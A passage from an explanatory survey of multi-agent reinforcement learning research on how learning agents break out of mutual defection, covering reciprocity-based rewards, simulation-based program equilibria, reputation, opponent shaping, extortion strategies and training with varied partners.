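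The agent keeps a smoothed estimate of its partner's degree of cooperation and sets its own degree slightly higher, by an amount Wang and colleagues call the reciprocation level. Suppose the level is 0.05, both agents start at 0, and each estimates the other's degree perfectly and responds at once. Both reach 0.05 after one update, 0.1 after two, and full cooperation after 20. With a level of 0, they would stay at 0. An agent facing a constant defector stays at 0.05, so it keeps taking a small loss.

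Wang and colleagues tested pairs of these agents in two games, with every combination of cooperative and defecting starting policies, and every pair reached full cooperation. The hardest case was when both agents started with the defecting policy. In the Apple-Pear game, one agent prefers apples and the other pears, and cooperating means leaving the other's favourite fruit alone. Pairs started cooperating within a few episodes. An agent close to its own favourite fruit picks it up whether its policy is cooperative or not, and the partner's network tends to identify this as cooperation. The partner then cooperates more, and the first agent reciprocates.

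Cooperation in Apple-Pear thus began partly because a self-interested act was mistaken for an offer to cooperate. The rule of answering with slightly more cooperation then amplified this apparent offer. The experiments do not separate the effect of the misreading from that of the reciprocation level.

Cooperation took longer in Fruit Gathering, where agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. Wang and colleagues explain that the network's estimate of cooperation depends mainly on how often an agent fires, so both agents have to collect fruit without firing before either looks cooperative. The settings probably also contributed. In Apple-Pear each new reading replaced the old estimate, whereas in Fruit Gathering a new reading had a weight of only 2 per cent.

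The agent also did reasonably well against a partner that switched between full cooperation and full defection. It earned more than an agent that always cooperated, and the pair's joint reward was higher than if the agent had always defected. The agent's estimates were less accurate when the partner switched quickly, because it needed several episodes to detect each change.

### Programs that simulate each other

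The same deadlock can occur in a single round if the players act through computer programs that read each other's code. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs the player's move. An early proposal was a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If two people write this program independently and one of them adds an extra space, their programs will not cooperate.

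A more natural idea is to run the other program and copy its move. In episode *49* of the AXRP podcast, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld explains to Filan (2026) why this fails when both players do it. Program A runs B to find out its move, but B begins by running A, which runs B again, and so on without end. Neither program ever produces a move to copy, even though each would cooperate if the other did.

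Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this by giving the program a small probability ε of cooperating without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and copies the move that program makes against it. When two such programs meet, each simulation in the chain has a probability ε of being the last. The innermost program cooperates and each program above it copies that move, so both players always cooperate.

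Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call this program a grounded fair bot in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. With ε = 0.05, a chain contains 20 program runs on average. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, with each level of simulation standing for an earlier round. Oesterheld also shows how to convert other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way. The converted programs keep the properties of the original strategies.

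Against a program that always defects, the grounded program defects with probability 1 − ε. At the standard payoffs, it earns 1 − ε on average and the defector earns 1 + 4ε, the same as for generous tit-for-tat with q = ε. As with generous tit-for-tat, ε can be at most 1/3, because a partner that defects slightly more often gains 2 points for each extra defection and loses 3 points each time the program copies one.

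A program can also avoid the endless chain by searching for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperating if it finds one. When two copies of this program play each other, a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that the proof exists, so both find it and cooperate, even though the reasoning looks as circular as before. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld points out that the outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. If each searched for a proof that the other defects, and defected on finding it, both would defect by the same theorem. The programmer still has to build in a preference for cooperation, this time by choosing which statement the programs try to prove.

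Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical than proof, because one can run a large neural network even when it may be impossible to prove anything about its output. Simulation also avoids the trade-off in generous tit-for-tat, where less forgiveness means a longer deadlock between copies. Two grounded programs cooperate in their only round however small ε is, and the only drawback of a smaller ε is a longer computing time. Reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts the expected loss against a defector from 0.05 points to 0.01 and lengthens the average chain from 20 program runs to 100.

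## Position three: reward agents for reciprocating and let someone else lead

Generous tit-for-tat and the grounded program both need a move labelled "cooperate" that they can play occasionally, and grid worlds have no such move. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a cooperative policy on the players' joint reward to fill that role. This works less well in a game like Cleanup, where the best joint policies have some players cleaning while others eat, so a partner that spends its time eating may be doing its part or free-riding.

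In position three, the designer gives the agent an intrinsic reward for treating others as they treat it. The agent learns from experience what that involves, without a move-by-move definition of cooperation. Selfish learners tend to lose the habit of returning cooperation in self-play. An intrinsic reward can preserve it because the agent receives the reward for its response, whatever the partner does next. But the agent gets no reward for going first, so the first cooperative act has to come from another source.

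### Imitators and innovators

Eccles and colleagues trained two kinds of agent side by side. An innovator is an ordinary selfish learner. An imitator receives the game's reward plus a penalty,

−(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)²,

so it loses as much for being nicer than the innovator as for being nastier. Niceness is a running score of how an agent's recent actions affect others. An action's weight in the score falls by 5 per cent per step, so it halves in about 14 steps. The memory has to be short because the innovator can learn only from a response that comes within the same episode.

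Eccles and colleagues scored niceness in two ways. In the first, the designer chooses the scores for each game, such as −1 for taking a coin of the partner's colour in Coins or +1 for removing a piece of waste in Cleanup. In the second, a neural network estimates how much each of the innovator's actions raises or lowers the imitator's future reward. The imitator applies the same network to its own actions, so both players need the same actions, observations and payoffs. In Coins, the network gave an average score of −0.35 for taking the partner's coin and almost exactly 0 for taking the player's own.

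### What two imitators would do alone

A simple model shows why the imitator needs a different kind of partner. (It is a worked example, not a published result.) Suppose niceness runs from 0 to 1, and each unit costs the agent c and gives the other agent b, where b is larger than c. An imitator with niceness x, facing a partner with niceness y, receives

b × y − c × x − w × (x − y)²,

where w is the weight of the matching penalty. If only the penalty mattered, any matched level would be stable, and two imitators that never helped each other would match as well as two that always did. The game's own reward removes this indifference. With the partner's niceness fixed, the imitator does best at

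x = y − c/(2w),

which is slightly below its partner. With c = 1 and w = 5, the gap is 0.1. If two imitators start at full niceness and adjust in turn, they move to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on until both reach 0.

An innovator has no matching penalty. Each extra unit of niceness lowers the innovator's payoff by 1 but also raises it by b, because its partner, an imitator, follows it. With b = 3, the innovator does best at full niceness, where the imitator settles at a niceness of 0.9 and the innovator earns 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7. If the innovator were never nice, both would earn 0.

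The model slightly understates how well two imitators might do. An imitator that learned how promptly its partner matches would have the same reason as an innovator to be nicer, although it would incur the matching penalty whenever it got ahead. Eccles and colleagues also rescale the penalty during training to keep it a fixed share of the total reward. The effective w therefore rises as the gap shrinks, which would slow the decline but not reverse it.

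They did not train a group of only imitators, which they call "an obvious extension" that would resemble conformity. Their rule that imitators must not behave antisocially at the start of training is meant for groups with an innovator, because the innovator might otherwise never discover that kindness is rewarded.

### One innovator among imitators

In Coins, an innovator paired with an imitator earned more than two selfish agents did, and the pair left more of each other's coins alone. This held for both ways of scoring niceness, but neither version matched the near-perfect cooperation of approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Eccles and colleagues suggest that an agent gives its partner a clearer signal by switching between two distinct policies than by gradually changing how nice it is.

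In Cleanup, one innovator trained with four imitators. The group cleaned and earned far more than five selfish agents did. In a typical episode with the learned score, the innovator set off to clean the river from time to time, and several imitators joined it.

In Harvest, their third game, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never grow back once a patch is bare. Selfish agents learned to strip the patches early. On average, they picked apples 10 per cent of the way through the episode, compared with 50 per cent for a group that harvests evenly. Groups with imitators also began by overharvesting, but they recovered. Eccles and colleagues think scarcity helped, because each apple taken then has a larger effect on the other players and so gives the niceness network more to learn from. The recovery is encouraging because it shows that an innovator and its imitators can leave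 a bad state they reached together.

To check that the imitators were following the innovator in Cleanup, Eccles and colleagues trained another network to predict the agents' actions and measured how much each agent influenced the others. With the hand-written score, the innovator's influence on the imitators was 0.97, compared with about 0.3 for every other kind of pair. With the learned score, it was only 0.35, compared with about 0.2 for other pairs in the same group and 0.27 between selfish agents. The learned version therefore reciprocates much less clearly, though it earned nearly as much.

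The innovator cooperated only while the imitators were there. When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of a trained innovator together and let them continue learning, cleaning and rewards fell quickly. The innovator had learned to clean because cleaning led to more reward among imitators, and it unlearned the behavior once this was no longer true.

### Reciprocators and the running balance

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduces the Reciprocator, an agent that keeps track of how its partner has helped or harmed it. The agent gets an intrinsic reward for repaying those particular benefits and harms, rather than matching the partner's general level of niceness.

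The account uses a quantity called value influence. An action's value influence is the other player's expected return after that action, minus the return it would expect if the acting player behaved as it usually does. An ordinary action therefore has little influence, and an unexpected one can have a lot. At each step, the Reciprocator updates its balance:

new balance = old balance + partner's influence on it − its influence on the partner.

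It then receives an intrinsic reward of

old balance × its influence on the partner.

The agent gains by helping when the balance is positive and by doing harm when it is negative, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. When the balance is zero, as it is at the start, the intrinsic reward is zero for every action and gives the agent no reason to make the first offer.

A leader can emerge by chance. Suppose Reciprocators A and B each cooperate at random in 10 per cent of rounds and defect in the rest. This example uses the standard payoffs and counts only immediate rewards. In round 1, A happens to cooperate and B defects. B receives 5 where it would have expected 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so A's influence on B is 3.6. A receives 0 where it would have expected 0.3, so B's influence on A is −0.3. B's balance rises to 3.9 and A's falls to −3.9. The table shows the intrinsic reward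 for each choice in round 2 if the other player makes the choice that its own balance favours.

| Choice in round 2 | Influence on the other player | Intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|
| B cooperates | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| B defects | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| A cooperates again | 2.7 | −10.5 |
| A defects | −0.3 | 1.2 |

B has a strong incentive to reciprocate, even if A never cooperates again. A selfish learner in B's place would lose a point by reciprocating. Because B reciprocates, cooperating first increases A's reward from the game itself, so A can learn to do it.

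The intrinsic reward also discourages A from cooperating in round 2. A leader that meets a waiter has to cooperate twice, but A's second C would carry an intrinsic penalty of 10.5 because B still owes it. When the two agents' estimates agree, their balances are always equal and opposite, so the intrinsic reward never favours kindness from both at once. Steady mutual cooperation therefore has to come from what each agent has learned about the other's responses.

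The balance does give Reciprocators an advantage over two tit-for-tat players, who take turns defecting forever after one accidental defection. If A and B usually cooperate and A defects once by accident, B's balance falls to −3.1, which favours a single retaliation. That retaliation brings both balances back to zero, so neither agent has a reason to retaliate again.

### How Reciprocators perform

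Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where two cooperators average about −1 and two defectors about −2. The partners included a naive learner and three methods that account for how a partner learns (LOLA, M-MAML and MFOS).

| Partner | Reciprocator's average | Partner's average | Partner's average with its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 | −1.06 |
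| Naive learner | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 | −1.09 |
| M-MAML | −1.05 | −1.13 | −1.17 |
| MFOS | −1.06 | −0.98 | −1.01 |

The second row is the most informative because it shows that naive learners ended up defecting on each other, but a naive learner paired with a Reciprocator did almost as well as a full cooperator. Only MFOS gained an advantage over the Reciprocator, and it was small. The agents in this test learned from an exact formula for their expected payoffs, so they did not need lucky exploration to discover how a change of strategy would affect those payoffs.

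In Coins, where the agents had to learn from play, two Reciprocators quickly learned to collect their own colour. They averaged about 8 reward per 32 steps, compared with about 2 for a version of LOLA that has to estimate its partner's policy. A naive learner also took a larger share of its own coins when it trained with a Reciprocator. It collected about as many coins as before, so its preference had changed and it had not just been crowded out. Zhou and colleagues started with untrained agents, whose moves are still fairly random, so these results don't show whether two Reciprocators could escape a deadlock that had already formed.

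When Zhou and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with sampled games, the Reciprocator's cooperation with a naive learner rose and fell in cycles. They attribute the cycles to how influence depends on expectations. The Reciprocator first learns something like tit-for-tat, and the naive learner responds by cooperating reliably. Once that cooperation is expected, its measured influence falls towards zero and the intrinsic reward fades. The game's reward then outweighs it, and the Reciprocator starts to exploit its partner. The partner defects more often, its actions become influential again, and the intrinsic reward brings the Reciprocator back to cooperation.

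This is a weakness because the most dependable partner gets the least credit. Updating the expectations more slowly would delay the problem, and Zhou and colleagues already estimate them from several past batches of play, partly to stop a partner from manipulating the estimates. They chose the weight of the intrinsic reward by hand, and their method requires each agent to see the other's actions and rewards.

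### A protocol that makes the first offer

The first offer can also be a message. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built a protocol called MATE in which agents reward each other with tokens of a fixed value x. After every step of the game:

1. An agent checks whether its situation is at least as good as it expected. If so, it sends each neighbour a token as thanks, which adds x to the neighbour's reward.
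2. Each neighbour that receives a token checks whether its own situation, with the token included, is at least as good as it expected. It replies with x if so and with −x if not.
3. Each agent adds to its game reward the largest token it received as thanks and the lowest reply to its own thanks.

An agent that has just exploited its neighbour sends thanks, and the neighbour, still worse off than expected, replies with a penalty. Step 1 serves as an opening C, since the agent can send thanks without first receiving any kindness, as long as its situation at least meets its expectations.

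Phan and colleagues tested how much this step matters by letting one agent in four-player Coins break the protocol. The group cooperated less when that agent never sent thanks than when it sent thanks but ignored the replies, and least when it left the protocol altogether. In a twelve-player version of Harvest, where agents communicate only with those nearby, none of these changes reduced cooperation.

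A friendly first message is not enough to ensure cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents using the same protocol cooperated when they judged their situation by its estimated long-term value, but ended in mutual defection when they compared each reward with their past average. The size of the token also matters. In four-player Coins, a value of 1 worked best. With smaller tokens, agents behaved more like ordinary selfish learners, and with larger ones, one agent often bribed the rest to stay away while it collected the coins. With large tokens in Harvest, most agents found it more profitable to exchange tokens while idle than to pick apples.

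### Does the intrinsic reward change the game?

One objection is that agents with an extra reward for reciprocating are no longer playing the original game. If both agents have this reward, their cooperation may show only that the designer replaced the dilemma with an easier problem.

Zhou and colleagues raise this objection and reply that their reward encourages an agent to shape its partner's behaviour, which can take the form of cooperation, and does not reward "cooperation for cooperation's sake". The worked example partly supports them. During steady mutual cooperation the balances are near zero, so the intrinsic reward adds almost nothing to the payoff for CC. But it adds a great deal to the payoff for answering a first offer, which is the step where self-interested learners fail. The objection is weaker when only one player has the intrinsic reward. The naive learner in Coins and the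 innovator in Cleanup play for the original rewards, and both become more cooperative.

MATE changes the game much more directly. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) works out the effect of MATE's tokens on the prisoner's dilemma. It also proposes an alternative, DRIVE, in which agents exchange the differences between their rewards. This in effect swaps the payoffs of a defector and the cooperator it exploits. The table applies the paper's formulas to the standard payoffs and shows what the first player receives.

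| Moves (own, partner's) | Original game | MATE, x = 1 | DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| C, D | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| D, C | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| D, D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a token of 1, cooperating yields a higher payoff than defecting against a cooperator and the same payoff against a defector. Any larger token makes cooperating better in both cases, which removes the dilemma. In general, the token x must be at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. If every payoff were ten times larger, the token would have to be ten times larger too. When Altmann and colleagues varied the scale of the rewards during training, MATE agents cooperated much less in nearly every test, while DRIVE agents kept cooperating because the differences they exchange scale with the rewards. However, DRIVE depends on agents reporting their rewards truthfully.

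Phan and colleagues concede the objection. Senders lose no reward when they send tokens, so the protocol adds reward to the game, which they describe as "fundamentally changing the game". Altmann and colleagues accept that DRIVE also changes the game and defend this as ordinary reward design. That defence is fair if one designer controls every agent and wants the group to do well, but it doesn't help a designer who controls only one agent and can't make the others join the protocol.

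Morri and colleagues object to Eccles and colleagues' method for a similar reason and present their own as leaving the reward unchanged. The two methods differ less than that suggests, because Morri and colleagues' agent adds an estimate of its partner's value to its own Q-values and so also learns to maximise something other than its reward from the game.

One way to test the objection is to train agents with altered rewards and then remove the alteration, as *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020) does. During training, each agent's reward depended to a random degree on the others' rewards, and the agents were uncertain about these social preferences. In the test, each agent was rewarded only for its own results, but the agents still cooperated with each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and defected against a partner that always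 defected. Agents trained selfishly ended up always defecting. Reciprocity can therefore outlast the reward that produced it, at least in agents that have stopped learning. The innovators that Eccles and colleagues separated from their imitators were still learning, and soon returned to free-riding.

### One agent leads through reputation

An intrinsic reward can also discourage the first offer. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cite an earlier method that multiplies an agent's reward by a factor that rises with its reputation. The factor also multiplies losses, so an agent with a good reputation that cooperates with a defector loses more than one with a poor reputation would. Their own method, COOPER, has no intrinsic reward, and each agent learns how to rate others and how to act on the ratings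 from the game's rewards alone.

In the most relevant experiment, one COOPER agent joins nine others that cooperate only with a player whose reputation is above 0.5. Reputations run from −1 to 1 and start at 0. They rise by 0.25 when a player cooperates and fall by 0.25 when it defects. The nine would therefore defect on one another forever, because each waits for another player to cooperate first, and to do so several times rather than once.

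The COOPER agent learned to cooperate until its reputation passed the threshold and the others began to cooperate with it. It then rated them more highly and shared these ratings with its neighbours in the network. Their improved reputations led them to cooperate with one another too. The effect was strongest when the COOPER agent had many connections.

Gossip probably made leading worthwhile. In the game, cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 0.3 and raises the other player's by 0.5. Without gossip, the agent would have to cooperate three times with each partner before that partner responded, losing 0.9. Mutual cooperation then earns 0.2 per meeting, and two agents meet only about five times in an episode, so the agent would not recover its loss. With gossip, cooperating with one partner also counts towards getting others to respond.

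The leader here, as in Cleanup, is a selfish learner, and it leads because its partners respond reliably. When all ten agents were COOPER agents, no agent's response was fixed in advance. They cooperated in about 73 per cent of encounters in a network with a few highly connected members, while ordinary selfish learners fell into defection. With the same amount of training, cooperation was about 40 per cent for 30 agents and 34 per cent for 60. Surprisingly, cooperation was highest when every reputation began at 0 and lowest, at 38 per cent, when every reputation began perfect. Song and colleagues suspect that when reputations can only fall, agents find it harder to tell good partners from bad. When agents could spread false ratings, cooperation dropped to 47 per cent.

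The norm these agents developed is also less like reciprocity than you would expect from their cooperation rate. In a fully connected group, they tended to alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Song and colleagues argue that this is stable because an agent that defects in a cooperative round gains 0.3 in that round but loses 0.3 in the next. But in their simplified version of the norm, an agent's next move depends only on its own last move, so a partner that always defected would average 0.25 per round, compared with 0.1 if it followed the norm.

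Other experiments have needed many more leaders. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), about 20 per cent of the population had to be fixed reciprocators before the rest, which were Q-learners, reliably cooperated, whatever the size of the population. The two results are consistent because the nine agents around COOPER already had a rule for returning cooperation and only needed another agent to start. Without such a rule, the Q-learners had to meet reciprocators often enough to learn that cooperating would earn them more reward.

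*You Only Align Once* (2026) reports both patterns among language-model agents. In one game, a single agent trained to cooperate roughly doubled the group's cooperation when agents could broadcast messages to everyone. In Sugarscape, a simulated economy with trade, a few cooperative agents were not enough. Late in the simulation, trades between ordinary agents succeeded 9.7 per cent of the time when a fifth of the population was trained to be altruistic, and 55.3 per cent when half was. Agents whose early offers were rejected became more self-interested and stayed that way. Uncooperative behaviour also spread. A single uncooperative agent placed in a group of unmodified models cut the group's cooperation score from 62 to 13.

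## Position four: train agents to influence each other's learning, among varied partners

In position three, an agent goes first because its partners already respond to it, and they respond because a designer gave them a reward or a rule for it. Position four requires no such reward or rule. Each agent maximises only its own payoff from the game, but it considers how its behaviour changes what its partner learns. This gives it a selfish reason to make its partner more cooperative. The argument is that if both agents have this reason, nobody has to tell either of them to go first.

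Researchers call training an agent to influence how others learn "opponent shaping", even when the others are potential partners. Early methods calculated the partner's next learning step. More recent ones train the agent with varied partners, so it learns from experience that partners adapt.

### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first of these methods, LOLA. Unlike a naive learner, a LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take one naive learning step, and it raises the payoff it expects after that step. The change it makes is proportional to

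(effect of own policy on own payoff) + η × (effect of partner's policy on own payoff) × (effect of own policy on the partner's learning step),

where η is the assumed size of the partner's step. The first term is the whole of naive learning. The second is large when the agent would gain from a change in its partner and can also bring that change about.

This example shows how the second term affects a deadlock. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3, with no discounting. Each agent learns p, its chance of cooperating after the other's C, and q, its chance after the other's D. Both probabilities start at zero, so the agents always defect. The rule then puts these pressures on each agent.

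| | From its own payoff | From the partner's learning |
|---|---|---|
| p (cooperate after a C) | 0 | +9η |
| q (cooperate after a D) | −1 | −6η |

LOLA raises p, even though neither agent has yet seen a C, because a higher p would reward the partner for cooperating, but it leaves q at zero because a higher q would reward defecting. It therefore begins by turning two constant defectors into agents that each wait for the other to cooperate first. Once both agents' p exceeds 1/3, however, each agent gains more than it loses by offering a C after a D, so the first term starts to push q upwards. With η at 0.01, the total pressure on q turns positive when p reaches about 0.37.

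Foerster and colleagues experimented with a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gave each agent −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The agents had memory-one policies and could calculate their expected payoffs exactly.

| Pair | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

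Two LOLA agents usually learned something close to tit-for-tat. A LOLA agent paired with a naive learner did better than its partner, though the naive learner also did better than it would have with another naive learner. Foerster and colleagues then tried an agent that assumes its partner uses LOLA. It earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than a second LOLA agent would have earned, so the extra layer of anticipation didn't help.

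In Coins, where the agents had to make their estimates from play, about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they could read their partner's policy directly. The figure fell to about 60 per cent when they had to infer that policy from the partner's moves.

LOLA is also inconsistent when both agents use it, as *COLA* (2022) points out. Each agent wrongly assumes that the other is naive, so it expects to shape its partner without being shaped in return.

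Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, 2022) found a more practical problem with LOLA. Two neural networks that behave identically can have very different policies after one LOLA update, because their internal weights can differ. When the networks remembered the whole game, pairs of LOLA agents often learned to defect forever.

Their replacement, POLA, penalises changes in behaviour instead of changes in weights. At each update, the agent looks for the policy that maximises its reward after the partner's update, minus a penalty for how much its own behaviour would change. POLA pairs cooperated almost all the time in the same game, and they defected against a partner that always defected. They also cooperated more than LOLA pairs in a three-by-three version of Coins. The exact calculation is usually intractable, so Zhao and colleagues approximate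 it, which typically takes many simulated games per update.

### Extortion

LOLA and POLA both need a model of how the partner learns. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues removed that requirement in *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (2025). Their learning-aware agent maximises its total reward over a series of games with a partner that updates its policy between games, so it can learn by trial and error that its actions in one game affect how the partner plays the next.

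Against naive learners, these agents learned extortion, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extorting player gets its partner to cooperate and keeps the larger share of the gains. It does this by fixing the ratio between the two players' gains over mutual defection, whatever the partner does.

The formula that Meulemans and colleagues give can be applied to the standard payoffs. Without discounting, an extorter that takes two points of gain for every one it leaves its partner can play as follows:

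- after mutual cooperation, cooperate with probability 7/9
- after defecting on a cooperator, cooperate with probability 2/3
- after being exploited, or after mutual defection, defect.

The next table gives the average payoffs per round when the partner cooperates at a fixed rate.

| Partner's cooperation rate | Extorter's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.79 | 1.39 |
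| 50% | 2.47 | 1.74 |
| 75% | 3.05 | 2.02 |
| 100% | 3.50 | 2.25 |

The partner earns more in each successive row of the table, so a naive learner keeps moving down the rows until it cooperates every round. It then averages 2.25 points per round, while the extorter averages 3.5, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

An agent that always defects earns 3 points a round against a partner that still cooperates half the time, which beats the extorter's 2.47. A naive learner would therefore prefer constant defection. But the partner then learns to defect too, which lowers the agent's payoff to 1. An agent that takes later games into account does better to give up some points now and teach its partner to cooperate.

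Meulemans and colleagues checked this at the least promising point, where the agents always defect. When some partners are naive learners, learning pushes the agent to change only one of its five probabilities, the chance of cooperating after it has defected on a cooperator. So the agent first learns to return a partner's cooperation, as in the LOLA example.

The extorter in the table never cooperates first after mutual defection. Its naive partner has to, and it does because its random starting policy still makes it cooperate some of the time. When the partner cooperates, the extorter cooperates in return with probability 2/3, well above the 0.28 needed for a single attempt to be worthwhile.

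### From two extorters to cooperation

If two of these extorters meet and neither learns, they eventually both defect in the same round, and after that neither cooperates again.

Learning changes this, because the best reply to an extorter is to cooperate. An agent being extorted gets a fixed third of whatever the pair gains over mutual defection. The pair scores 2 points in total when both defect and 5 or 6 otherwise. So when two extorters meet, either can raise its own payoff by starting to cooperate occasionally after mutual defection, even though its partner gains twice as much. When Meulemans and colleagues trained agents to extort naive learners and then paired them with each other, the agents moved from extortion to cooperation.

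To learn to cooperate, an agent needs both naive learners and other learning-aware agents as partners. Naive learners give it a reason to extort rather than defect. Once it extorts, meeting other learning-aware agents gives it a reason to cooperate instead. In a population that mixed the two, the learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other. Those that began by cooperating only about 1 per cent of the time soon learned to shape the naive learners. They learned only later to open with C, because extortion gives no reason to do so, and cooperation between them then rose abruptly.

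A population made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Such an agent updates its policy only after a whole series of games, so its partner never sees it learn. Neither agent can discover that returning cooperation would change the other's behavior, so the problem reduces to ordinary self-play.

This account also explains when LOLA works. LOLA models its partner as a naive learner that starts from the real partner's current policy. If it looks ahead only a few learning steps, the modeled learner still resembles the real partner, so the agent in effect trains against both kinds of partner at once. When Meulemans and colleagues had it look ahead 20 steps, the modeled learner drifted away from the real partner, and the two agents tried to extort each other and earned little.

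The three steps come from games in which the agents could calculate payoffs exactly. Meulemans and colleagues then repeated the test with neural networks that learned from sampled play, in series of 20 games of 10 rounds. Three-quarters of the partners were naive, and the agents weren't told which kind they were facing. The learning-aware agents again cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners.

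The same networks fell into mutual defection when they learned with the rule from MFOS, the method that gained a small advantage over the Reciprocators in position three. The outcomes differ because the two rules handle batches differently. A naive learner averages its update over many games played in parallel, here 16, so any one action by the agent has only about a sixteenth of the influence on what the naive learner learns. Meulemans and colleagues scale down the agent's immediate reward to match, but MFOS does not, so immediate reward outweighs the small signal that the naive learner is adapting.

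### A single game against unlabelled partners

Training with naive learners is awkward because the designer has to maintain two classes of agent that learn at different speeds. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that one class is enough if the agents can adapt during a game.

Their agents are sequence models, neural networks that read the whole history of a game and can adapt their behaviour during it without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning. An agent that learns this way can be extorted within a game, just as a naive learner can be between games. Its weights also change between games, slowly enough for it to learn to exploit partners that adapt. Every agent can therefore be both the naive learner and the extorter.

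Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. In each round, both players earned 1 point if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. An agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed memory-one strategy whose five probabilities were each a random number between 0 and 1. It was not told which kind of partner it had and had to work this out from the moves.

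Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods. One was A2C, a standard algorithm in which each agent maximises its own reward. The other, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the next move, observation and reward. The agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours moves with better predicted results. They pretrained the network on 200,000 games between random memory-one strategies.

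On average over ten runs, the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other under both methods. Weis and colleagues then examined the parts of the process to see whether it followed the three steps.

1. They trained an agent only against random memory-one strategies. It learned to identify its partner within a game and settle on a good reply.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
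3. They paired two extorters and let both learn. Each drew more cooperation from the other during a game, and the weight updates then reinforced it.

The third step was less reliable with A2C. Those extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The A2C extorter had also learned a more irregular and more profitable way to exploit its partner, earning about 1.25 points a round compared with about 0.9 for the other method. Two agents that have each learned to exploit one particular partner's quirks may give each other less incentive to cooperate than two that follow a regular extortion strategy.

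### Why removing the variety or adding labels brings back the deadlock

Weis and colleagues ran the full experiment twice more, changing one condition each time. In one version, they removed the random strategies, so learning agents met only each other. In the other, they kept the random strategies but revealed the partner's identity at the start of each game. Both versions ended in mutual defection.

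The first result is the familiar failure of self-play. Random strategies prevent it because they never learn to defect, and some of them reward cooperation throughout training. By a rough calculation that looks only one round ahead, cooperating after mutual defection is worthwhile at these payoffs if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating by more than 0.5. About one in eight random strategies meets that condition, which is too few to make cooperating with everybody worthwhile but gives an agent a reason to watch how each partner responds.

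This version changed two things at once for the predictive method, because Weis and colleagues also replaced the 200,000 preliminary games with random moves. The A2C agents had no such preparation, so their collapse is clearer evidence that the partners themselves matter.

The second result is more surprising, because those agents met just as many kinds of partner. Each partner's label either described a random strategy in full, including its probabilities, or identified a learning agent. An agent could therefore use the label to choose the right reply to each random strategy and keep a separate policy for other learners. Only games between learners would train that policy, so it developed as it would in self-play.

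Training with varied partners gives an agent a reason to test and adapt to them. Without labels identifying each partner's type, the agent can't reserve this habit for the partners that first made it useful. Two learners therefore both test and adapt when they play each other, in games where they would otherwise deadlock.

### Uncertain preferences and past versions

An earlier experiment created the uncertainty differently. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Bowen Baker gave agents randomised social preferences, meaning concern for each other's reward, and let them see only a noisy reading of these preferences. The agents had the preferences during training but not in the test.

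The preferences give one agent a reason to cooperate first. In Baker's game, each agent received 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 4 and the cooperator received −2. At these payoffs, an agent that gives more than a third of its weight to its partner's reward does better by cooperating in any single round, whatever the partner does. If that agent knows its own weighting and its partner is unsure of both agents' weightings, the partner's best guide is the first agent's behaviour, so the partner learns to follow it.

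Baker tested whether the two agents had to know different things.

| What the agents knew about their preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Same noisy reading, same degree of uncertainty | Mutual defection, no reciprocity |
| Different readings, same degree of uncertainty | Cooperation, but often with constant defectors too |
| Different readings, different degrees of uncertainty | Cooperation and clear reciprocity |

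Noise alone was therefore not enough. If both agents are equally well informed, neither has any reason to treat the other's moves as information.

In training, each agent also had a 10 per cent chance of playing with a policy from an earlier point in the run, which Baker found greatly stabilised reciprocity. This is probably because older versions behave differently from the current one, so an agent keeps meeting both cooperators and defectors after the current population has settled down. Without the older versions, it would have little use for the ability to tell cooperators from defectors and might lose it.

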